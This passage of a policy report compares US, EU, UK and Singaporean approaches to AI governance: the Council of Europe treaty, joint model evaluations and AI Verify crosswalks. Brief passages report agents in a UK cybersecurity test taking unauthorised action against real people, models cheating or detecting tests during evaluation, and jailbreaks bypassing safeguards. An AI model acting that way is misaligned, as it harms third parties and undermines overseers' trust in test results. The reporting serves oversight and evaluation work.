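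The defence of the compromise was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The concession won an American signature, but the benefit of American membership depends on the United States ratifying the treaty, which it is not expected to do. Any government that does ratify can use the weaker route for private companies. This makes little difference in the EU, where the AI Act already applies, but it matters more in countries with few binding AI rules. The treaty's duties on public authorities are a better argument in its favour, since the compromise left them intact outside national security and defence. They would cover decisions on welfare benefits, asylum and policing, which can seriously harm the people concerned.

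### Who brokered the agreement?

This case passes the first of the five tests for a broker more clearly than the summits or the Hiroshima Process. The United States and the EU held incompatible positions on a specific clause, and their dispute nearly kept the most important signatory out of the treaty. However, they disagreed about substance and already had a channel for talks, since their officials were negotiating in the same committee.

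Britain, Canada and Japan had access to both sides but sided with the United States. Japan had objected to the treaty's broad scope before the American proposal became public, so it was probably pursuing its own preference. The three countries may well have affected the result, because the Commission stood to lose several signatures instead of one. If so, they did it by strengthening the American position, and there is no sign that they brought a compromise to the Europeans.

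Britain made a technical contribution through the Alan Turing Institute, a research body that helped the Council of Europe develop HUDERIA. HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States can use it without signing the treaty, and a training course in June 2025 drew participants from 30 countries. It could make American and European testing methods more alike if authorities on both sides adopted it, but there is no evidence yet that they have.

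Schneider is the best candidate for a broker. Switzerland belongs to neither bloc, and his position gave him regular contact with both. He also prepared the drafts, including the July 2023 version, which no longer regulated companies directly. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) explains that the draft combined provisions already agreed in the committee with proposals Schneider had written with the secretariat's help. The final treaty also separates public from private duties, as Switzerland had asked in 2022. But the United States wanted the same separation, so this does not prove that the Swiss were responsible.

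Stronger evidence would resemble the December draft's article on public consultation, which sets rival wordings beside a "Proposal by the Secretariat, as mandated by the Committee". The final article follows that proposal almost word for word. The draft's options for the scope carry no such label. Schneider may have mediated at the informal drafting meetings that the committee arranged in the second half of 2023 to resolve the remaining disputes, but the minutes are confidential. When Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025, it told her they were not public. The committee had also excluded campaigners from the drafting at American request, according to a Euractiv report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*.

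The available evidence suggests that the United States and the EU struck the bargain themselves. The United States proposed the opt-in, and Hoxtell credits the European Commission with the requirement that every party declare its choice. After the January stalemate, Akin Gump wrote that it was largely up to the EU and the United States to resolve the dispute. Both had a reason to settle without a mediator, since the EU wanted American participation and the United States wanted a say in the first binding treaty on AI.

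The treaty has not changed the law in the EU or the United States. The European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law, and the United States is not yet bound by it. As signatories, the two now share a definition of an AI system. It closely matches the one in the AI Act, but the drafters took it from the OECD.

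## Sharing model evaluations: the UK-US agreement and the network of institutes

The negotiators of the Council of Europe treaty argued over what governments should require of companies. Government scientists who test AI models can work together without settling that question. Britain has done more than any other middle power to organise this cooperation.

An agreement between two AI safety or security institutes can let them share methods (test questions, software and ways of scoring), exchange staff, test the same model in parallel, and show each other their results. Methods are the easiest to share, since an institute can publish them. Results are harder to share because they may expose weak points in a company's product and, in a field like biology, help an attacker.

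### The memorandum of April 2024

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists the British institute's founding functions as testing models before and after release, doing basic research and exchanging information with others. AISI (2024) reported a team of more than 30 technical researchers, a year after the responsible ministry had employed only one AI researcher.

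On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. They agreed to develop common tests, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, explore staff exchanges, and share information about the capabilities and risks of AI systems. A memorandum of this kind is not legally binding on either government.

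The agreement was in use by June. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart, which did not yet have access agreements. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two institutes could then test the same unreleased model side by side. They published joint reports on two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The table lists the areas they tested and the results on hacking tasks, and gives in brackets the best score among the earlier models used for comparison.

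| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint report | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development |
| American test: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% solved (35%) | 45% solved (35%) |
| British test: tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% solved (29%) | 36% solved (46%) |

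The two hacking tests ranked the models differently. On the American challenges, o1 beat every earlier model in the comparison, but on the British tasks it fell well short of the best one. Claude showed the opposite pattern. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* mentions that o1 had particular problems with reliability and tools, which may explain part of the gap. In 2024 the institutes were sharing results before they had a common method, and a minister who read only one institute's figures could have worried about the wrong model.

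The findings on Claude were more alarming in biology. According to the summary in the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the model, using specialist software, matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available jailbreaks, prompts that make a model break its rules, got past its safeguards in most cases.

Cooperation continued under President Trump. In 2025 both institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The US institute found two security flaws that an attacker could have used to take control of a session, and OpenAI fixed them. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the product's safeguards against biological misuse.

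### What Britain could not pass on

In June 2024 Britain had passed test results from a company to Washington, but it could not freely do the same for Brussels. Developers give the institute their unreleased models voluntarily and in confidence, and the detailed terms are not public. Such confidentiality normally prevents a tester from sharing the model, or unpublished findings about it, without the developer's consent. The institute's publications are consistent with these limits. In May 2024 it released results for models identified only by colours, and Raconteur counted just two detailed evaluations of named models, alongside a larger set of results on 22 anonymous ones.

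Security also limits what evaluators can publish, since releasing a reliable jailbreak is dangerous even if the developer agrees. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a rule that Canada's institute has proposed for such cases. Evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but hold back sensitive data sets on weapons and hacking, as well as what they learn about jailbreaks.

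British findings can also reach the EU's AI Office through developers, without an agreement between Britain and the EU. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to sending the office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

Britain can share its tools freely. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, open-source software that puts test questions to a model, records each step and scores the answers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Teams using the same software can rerun each other's tests, which would have made the conflicting figures of 2024 easier to explain.

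### Ten members and a change of name

Leaders at the Seoul summit had agreed that their institutes should cooperate, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU. Singapore also signed separate agreements on AI safety that month with the United Kingdom and the AI Office.

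All the main bodies have since changed their names, and "safety" has gone from each of them.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute, or AISI (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (2026) |
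| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The Network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety and described fairly well what the members could still agree to do.

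The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changed more. Its name includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. It still tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, its mission now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The EU, whose AI Act regulates American technologies, belongs to the same Network.

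CAISI is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and that the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. ABC News found that staff were informally reporting to a White House office and that the centre had stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely particular systems performed. Critics fear political interference, while others expect the move to bring the centre influence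 and money.

It has continued testing models and working on methods. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In November it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps a person carry out a task. The White House has been less open. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other governments cannot align their tests with the framework until they see it.

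### Three joint tests

The Network's members have run three joint exercises, all intended mainly to improve their methods.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test, a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and invented answers to questions about a supplied text. They wanted to find out where testers in different countries would get different results from the same model before a larger group tried joint testing.

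Singapore led the second test and presented it with Japan at the Paris summit in February 2025. The testers wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They gave Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another language model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language checked the grades.

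Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants concluded that translators have to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions. Few American or European companies had much reason to test in Telugu or Kiswahili, so the exercise probably would not have taken this form without Singapore.

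The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Britain, Singapore and Japan as the exercise's leaders. Singapore ran the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain ran the part on cybersecurity. The testers used tasks from public benchmarks and both open and closed models, and focused more on problems of method than on scores. An agent can finish its task correctly and still expose someone's private data along the way, so a tester who checks only the final result will miss the failure. In a 2026 paper on testing whole AI systems, Singapore's institute recommends measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it.

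The first two exercises used models that anyone could download. This avoided the problem of confidentiality, but the Network as a whole was not testing the unreleased frontier models that most worry governments. Britain and the United States tested those without the other members.

The American institute helped to lead the first exercise, but the reports on the second and third do not list it as a participant. The EU took part in both later exercises. Britain and Singapore took part in all three, so they were the most likely to pass on the lessons the Americans had helped to draw in 2024.

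### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when members met in Seoul that July. It is a manual for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers, and follows the order of an evaluator's work.

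The evaluator first decides what the test is for and defines the ability to be measured, then looks for an existing benchmark that measures it. A benchmark is of little use if all the best models already score near the top, or if the answers may have been in the model's training data. The evaluator then adjusts prompts and settings to bring out the model's full ability, a step called capability elicitation, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

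Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Evaluators who try twenty prompts and report the best score may have found the prompt that happens to suit those questions. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, evaluators might use 4 for first experiments, 146 for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the last 50 only once, to produce the score they report.

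Evaluators should then run a small trial, keep full records of the model's version, settings and answers, and check the automatic grader against human judgement. They also need to read the transcripts for signs that the model cheated, such as by looking up answers online, or detected that it was being tested. If both institutes had followed these steps in 2024, readers could have traced why their scores differed, even if the institutes had still used different hacking tasks.

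The references partly show where the guidance's material came from. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft, and cites it at almost every step. It takes the three-way split from the British institute and recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as testing software. It also draws on a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications and a joint British and American paper about analysing test records. It mentions EU rules only in a footnote on the Code of Practice.

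American methods thus became the basis of a text that the EU's AI Office shares as a member of the Network, and Britain coordinated the work. NIST (2026) had observed in February that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of the American institute's efforts, and it promised to keep advocating American interests in the Network. Britain turned the discussion into an agreed document while the American institute kept losing its directors. The United States did not need Britain to explain its draft to the other members, because it hosted the San Diego meeting.

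### What the AI Office does with it

The EU is an unusual member of the Network because its representative, the AI Office, is a regulator. The office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the AI Act or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

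The AI Office has taken part in the Network's exercises, but there is no public sign that it has used the Network's methods when questioning companies. Those questions were the only known enforcement as of November 2026.

The guidance would fit parts of the Code of Practice. As noted in its footnote, the Code requires a developer's evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (it holds under real conditions) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). Evaluators who keep the records that the Network recommends would find it much easier to show reproducibility. Under the Code, signatories should also keep up with the state of the art. The AI Office could treat the Network's guidance as part of that, in which case a method drafted in the United States would affect how companies comply with European law.

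This has not happened, and the guidance covers too little to settle a case. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, which the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to make. It also omits agents and uplift studies, although the members plan to take up agents next. Above all, it does not cover how to interpret results. A regulator has to decide what score makes a model too dangerous to sell, and the ten members have not agreed on anything about that.

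### Access that Washington can interrupt

AISI's position between companies and governments depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only new legislation could give it that power.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an official who told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

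Access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had dropped its request. The institute soon published new findings. AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that in December two OpenAI models completed the institute's hardest cybersecurity test, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

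Britain's reputation as a careful tester had also suffered in August, when AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri still think the institute is well placed to be an "honest broker", because it has exceptional technical staff and does not belong to either AI superpower (the United States or China). The staff are an advantage, and the spread of Inspect supports that part of the argument. The claim of independence is weaker, because a request from Washington that had no legal force interrupted the institute's most valuable work. A British law could require companies to hand over models before selling them in Britain, but an American developer might then face contradictory demands from two governments and could delay its British release. The AI Office has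 more leverage because it can fine the company and the European market is much larger.

### Britain and Canada renew their agreement

On 13 October 2026, two days after news of the restored access, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that dated from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces that the two governments will collaborate on compatible security standards and share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) for sensitive reports. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and testing methods, while "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

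Closer ties between middle powers give them someone to work with when Washington is unavailable. These ties do not supply the models they lack, since Canada, like Britain, depends on American developers for most frontier systems. If Britain and Canada share their most sensitive findings through intelligence channels, Washington could receive them through a route unavailable to Brussels, because the United States belongs to the Five Eyes and the EU does not.

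### Shared methods under separate laws

The evaluation agreements do better on the five tests for a broker when judged on methods. There was a gap to fill, at least from 2025, because US and EU ministers had stopped meeting in the Trade and Technology Council. Britain had working relations with both the American and European testing bodies, although the Network also linked the United States and the EU directly, and Britain's access to American models proved fragile. Contributions can be traced between members, since an American draft, British software and Singaporean test designs all went into one manual. Practice also changed, as institutes and evaluators in several countries adopted Inspect.

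Other causes explain part of this. Researchers publish their tests and copy each other's without government help, and American companies and nonprofits would have developed similar methods anyway. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes a growing consensus that existing evaluations fall short, even across jurisdictions that regulate differently. But agreement on the problem does not by itself produce shared testing methods. Britain paid for the software and coordinated the Network, and Singapore organised tests in languages that the largest developers had neglected.

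There is much less evidence of influence on law. No duty, threshold or penalty in the AI Act or in the American state laws can be traced to the Network or to the UK-US memorandum. California's lawmakers and the drafters of the EU Code wrote their rules on outside evaluators before the Network had agreed on any guidance. The American institute's new mission makes legal convergence less likely to start there. Its staff can help Europeans measure a model's abilities, but they have instructions to resist foreign rules that would make American companies act on the results.

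## Singapore: matching one framework to another

Singapore has tried to connect other governments' AI rules without asking any government to change its own. It draws up crosswalks, tables that match each requirement in one existing framework with its counterpart in another. A company that follows one framework can then see how much of the other it has already covered. A crosswalk needs agreement only between the bodies that own the two frameworks, whereas Japan's code and Britain's testing manual needed many governments to agree on a text.

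The method suits Singapore, which hosts many foreign companies but has too small a market to make them follow its rules. Nearly 6,000 American companies operate there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

### From advice to a checklist

Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The framework advises companies on who should be responsible for AI, how much people should be involved in its decisions, how to manage data and models, and what to tell customers. Singapore added voluntary versions for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. The generative AI version has nine dimensions, including incident reporting and testing.

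A company could follow this advice but have no way to show that it had. In May 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and Singapore's privacy regulator launched AI Verify, which consists of a checklist and testing software. The checklist covers eleven principles, such as transparency, security and fairness. Each item gives an outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence that would prove it, and the company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page lists 106 checks, with the number per principle ranging from one for explainability to 17 for safety.

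The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes AI Verify as a voluntary self-assessment that measures a system without setting a standard for it to meet. The first version of its software handled only models trained on labelled examples, such as those that score loan applications. IMDA extended AI Verify's checklist to generative AI in May 2025.

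The newest addition, a starter kit for testing AI agents, came out on 14 October 2026. Testers check whether an agent finished the job, which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On the day of the release, IMDA also named the first five firms it had accredited as AI testers, including PwC Singapore. Accreditation covers a tester's competence and finances but does not certify that any given product is safe.

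### One requirement in three frameworks

Singapore has matched AI Verify to two American texts and one international standard. The first American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the standards agency NIST. The crosswalk in NIST (2023) pairs broad categories, so a single American entry on risk culture corresponds to all of Singapore's fairness checks and most of its safety checks. The second American text is NIST's supplement on generative AI, for which the table in NIST (2025) is far more precise, matching individual actions over seven pages. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work and against which companies can be certified.

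As an example of the matching, the table shows how each framework covers incident handling. It uses the 2025 edition of the *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

| Framework | Entry | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile | GV-1.5-002 | Review how it responded to incidents and disclosed them, find the gaps and update its procedures |
| AI Verify | Accountability 9.5.4 | Run an incident management process, and keep documents on roles, reporting and reviews after each incident |
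| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.8.4 | Document a plan for telling users about incidents |
| AI Verify | Transparency 1.5.1 | Have a process for telling users about incidents, with a communication plan as evidence |

NIST's 2025 table pairs the first two entries directly. The ISO entry is harder to place because the 2024 crosswalk matches all of A.8 to five sections on transparency in an older edition of AI Verify. In the current edition, 1.5.1 is the closest match by subject. "Incidents" therefore covers two tasks, learning from a failure and telling the people it affected, and a company that relied only on the first pairing could do one and forget the other.

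Suppose the company sells software in the EU that ranks job applicants, and discovers that the software has been unlawfully marking down older people. Two duties in the AI Act will apply from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to cover hiring.

Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for reporting serious incidents. The company's file for 9.5.4 would meet much of this requirement once the company added the Act's definition of a serious incident, its reporting deadlines and the authorities to notify.

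Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A company would normally have to notify the authority in the country concerned within 15 days of learning of the incident. Nothing in the AI Verify file would satisfy this requirement, so a company could complete every check, hold the ISO certificate as well, and still break European law by failing to report an incident on time.

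The same distinction applies to the rules for the most powerful GPAI models. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents, and a good internal process helps with tracking and documenting them.

### What mutual recognition would add

A crosswalk saves a company paperwork because staff can reuse a procedure, a test record or a risk assessment, but it doesn't oblige a regulator to accept any of them. NIST and IMDA wrote their crosswalk tables as guidance, and neither agency enforces the AI Act.

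The ISO standard does not solve the problem either. Under the Act, a company can presume that it complies if it follows a European harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for that purpose, and the European standards bodies have been drafting their own standard on quality management.

In a mutual recognition agreement, two jurisdictions legally agree that each will accept test results or certificates from the other. The EU and the United States have had one since 1998 that covers telecoms equipment, among other products. An approved American laboratory can test a device against European rules, and European authorities must accept its certificate. The rules stay different, but the manufacturer avoids a second round of testing abroad.

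Article 39 of the AI Act allows testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of Europe's own certifiers, if they meet equivalent conditions. Singapore's accredited testers would be natural candidates, though they would have to apply the Act's requirements rather than AI Verify's.

Mutual recognition of AI certificates would bring limited gains. Under the EU AI Act, providers of hiring software assess their own systems, so there is no outside certificate to recognise. Outside certification matters mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. General-purpose AI models do not need a certificate, and the United States has no general federal approval for AI that Europe could accept in return.

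Singapore has negotiated such agreements with Finland and Germany, which both recognise its cybersecurity labels for consumer devices. With the EU as a whole, it has only held talks. In the *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025), published by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), the two sides promise to look for "potential synergies" between their cybersecurity certification schemes. The statement's passage on AI has no equivalent promise.

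### Agreements with Washington and Brussels

Singapore has a working relationship on AI with each side. In June 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced plans to map their frameworks for generative AI to each other, cooperate on testing and link their safety institutes. NIST published the table matching the frameworks eleven months later, under President Trump, so this technical work continued after the change of administration. In June 2026 the American standards body, ANSI, signed a memorandum on AI and other new technologies with its Singaporean counterpart (ANSI, 2026).

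The arrangement with the EU dates from November 2024. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) lists six areas: exchanging information, testing GPAI models together, building tools and benchmarks, setting standards, doing research, and following new trends. The partners include IMDA, Singapore's safety institute and the EU's AI Office, which gives Singapore direct contact with the officials who enforce the rules on GPAI models.

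Documented progress has been slow. A year after signing the arrangement, the two sides "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" it, and their most specific plan was to keep exploring exchanges on how to evaluate language models.

Cooperation on personal data had gone further. Under Singapore's chairmanship of ASEAN's digital ministers, the European Commission and ASEAN produced a joint guide to their standard contract clauses for sending data abroad. The guide helps companies that work in both regions comply with both sets of clauses. It applies Singapore's method to binding European law and would be a reasonable model for AI.

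### The ASEAN guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, when Singapore was chair. Singapore had in effect turned its own Model Framework into a guide for ten countries, since the advice in both falls under the same four headings: internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication.

The guide was also a setback for Brussels. Reuters had reported in October 2023 that EU officials were touring Asia to persuade governments to adopt binding rules like the EU's, while the draft guide went to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The ministers chose the lighter approach. The American government then promised "appropriate support" for work that included the guide. Judged by its form, the guide moved Southeast Asia closer to the American position and did nothing to bring the United States and the EU together.

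Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 policy documents from four international forums, including ASEAN, and argue in *Pragmatic pluralism* that different rules can do the same job. This implies that a framework should not be judged by its form. To reduce bias, for instance, the EU relies on legal compliance, while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. If they are right, governments can connect their systems without adopting a single model, which is the premise of every crosswalk.

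Their evidence supports only part of this. Policy documents can show that governments worry about the same problems, but they cannot show whether a voluntary notice reduces bias as much as an enforceable duty, because that depends on what companies do.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 AI researchers from eleven countries, and the following month they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It sorts the open problems into three groups: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them once they are in use. The Consensus also identifies research that competitors have a reason to share, such as better ways of measuring dangerous capabilities.

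American participants included the government's safety institute and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Participants from the EU included experts from France's safety institute. Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT helped to lead the work, along with Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

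The document drew most of its attention because Chinese scientists took part. American and European scientists meet often and had little need to go to Singapore to agree on research topics, but meetings between American and Chinese scientists had become rare. The document is a research agenda and does not commit any government to action. Singapore held the exchange again in May 2026.

### Who uses the tools

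The available figures cover tests, not the number of AI Verify users. In early 2025 IMDA and its subsidiary the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the toolkit, ran a pilot that paired 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). The applications include a hospital chatbot that guides junior doctors, a legal research tool and a Thai bank group's internal assistant.

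These are useful trials of real products, but 30 is a small number, and the companies are mostly Asian businesses that build on other firms' models. They are not the developers whose conduct Washington and Brussels are arguing about. AI Verify may be used much more widely than this, because anyone can download it and fill it in privately.

A European regulator could read an AI Verify report as background, but the report has no legal standing under the AI Act, and Singapore's arrangement with the AI Office does not change that. NIST, the American partner in the crosswalks, does not regulate AI companies, so it cannot grant approval.

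Texas may be an exception. Under its AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. The 2025 crosswalk could help such a company show that its AI Verify records cover the NIST profile. A court would still look at what the company had done, and the crosswalk alone would prove little.

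### Shaping rules or translating them

Tran, whose theory of selective alignment uses Singapore as its model case, calls the country a "rule-shaper rather than a rule-taker". The ASEAN guide supports this claim within Southeast Asia, and the Network's use of Singaporean tools in its testing manual also supports it. The timing does too, since AI Verify appeared eight months before NIST finished its framework, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that NIST was still holding public working groups when the two agencies began to cooperate.

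The wording of AI Verify suggests that most of the borrowing was by Singapore from NIST. One of NIST's requirements begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" and ends with a reference to organisational risk priorities. Outcome 9.12 in Singapore's 2025 edition begins and ends the same way, but in between it adds a list of resources (data, tooling, computing and people) that matches the headings in ISO/IEC 42001. The evidence for 9.5.4, the incident entry, includes an "after action review" of response and disclosure, which is also NIST's phrase.

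Singapore changed its own checklist to fit the American and international ones. That is sensible for a small trading economy and makes the crosswalks more accurate, but it brings Singapore closer to NIST and ISO rather than bringing NIST closer to the EU.

The AI Verify Foundation describes its framework as consistent with European ones, but it names mappings only to NIST's two texts, the Hiroshima code and the ISO standard. NIST had produced its own crosswalk to the proposed AI Act by 2023, and it mapped its framework directly to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, without needing Singapore as an intermediary for either. South Korea has also used the method, and NIST (2024) includes a crosswalk to a Korean guidebook with 67 items to verify. Companies are building a private alternative, the Appia Foundation, to write shared specifications for checking AI systems. The Linux Foundation (2026)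 launched it with members including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Ericsson and Siemens.

Singapore passes the access test most easily of the five tests for a broker, because it works with both NIST and the AI Office and neither has reason to see it as the other's envoy. There is also a gap to fill, since the United States and the EU have different procedures for the same risks. American requirements can be traced to Singapore through dated documents, but they do not reappear in European rules, and no American or European duty changed as a result. Some companies did change how they test, mostly in Asia. Where American and European companies' procedures do become more similar, the ISO standard and the companies' own wish for a single process are more likely causes than Singapore's work.

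A crosswalk between NIST's generative AI profile and the EU's Code of Practice would be a better test of the method than NIST's early table, which covered a proposal that legislators later changed, notably by adding detailed duties for general-purpose AI models. Singapore has the experience and contacts to help write it, and American developers would have an obvious use for it.

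## The Paris and New Delhi summits

The hosts of the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi had a harder task than Singapore, whose crosswalks leave every government's rules unchanged. They wanted governments to sign a common text just after the United States had turned against much of what the EU wanted in it. In February 2025, the EU signed France's statement, but the United States refused. A year later, both signed India's declaration, which contained much less.

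### France changes the subject

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. Only one of the summit's five themes, "Trust in AI", was close to the Bletchley agenda. The others were public-service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

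France also wanted investors. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, which made consensus harder but helped draw money to French AI. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion across Europe. France paired this with Current AI, a public-interest project that the Atlantic Council describes as a $400 million platform with backers in ten countries, including Germany, India and Kenya.

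Safety became a marginal topic at the Paris summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that organisations had to arrange talks on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

### The statement and the two refusals

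The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), had 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, as did Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid concentrated markets and make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". They supported a "human rights based" approach to AI and reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits in a single sentence. Their only practical plans were the public-interest platform and some observatories to study AI's effects on energy use and jobs.

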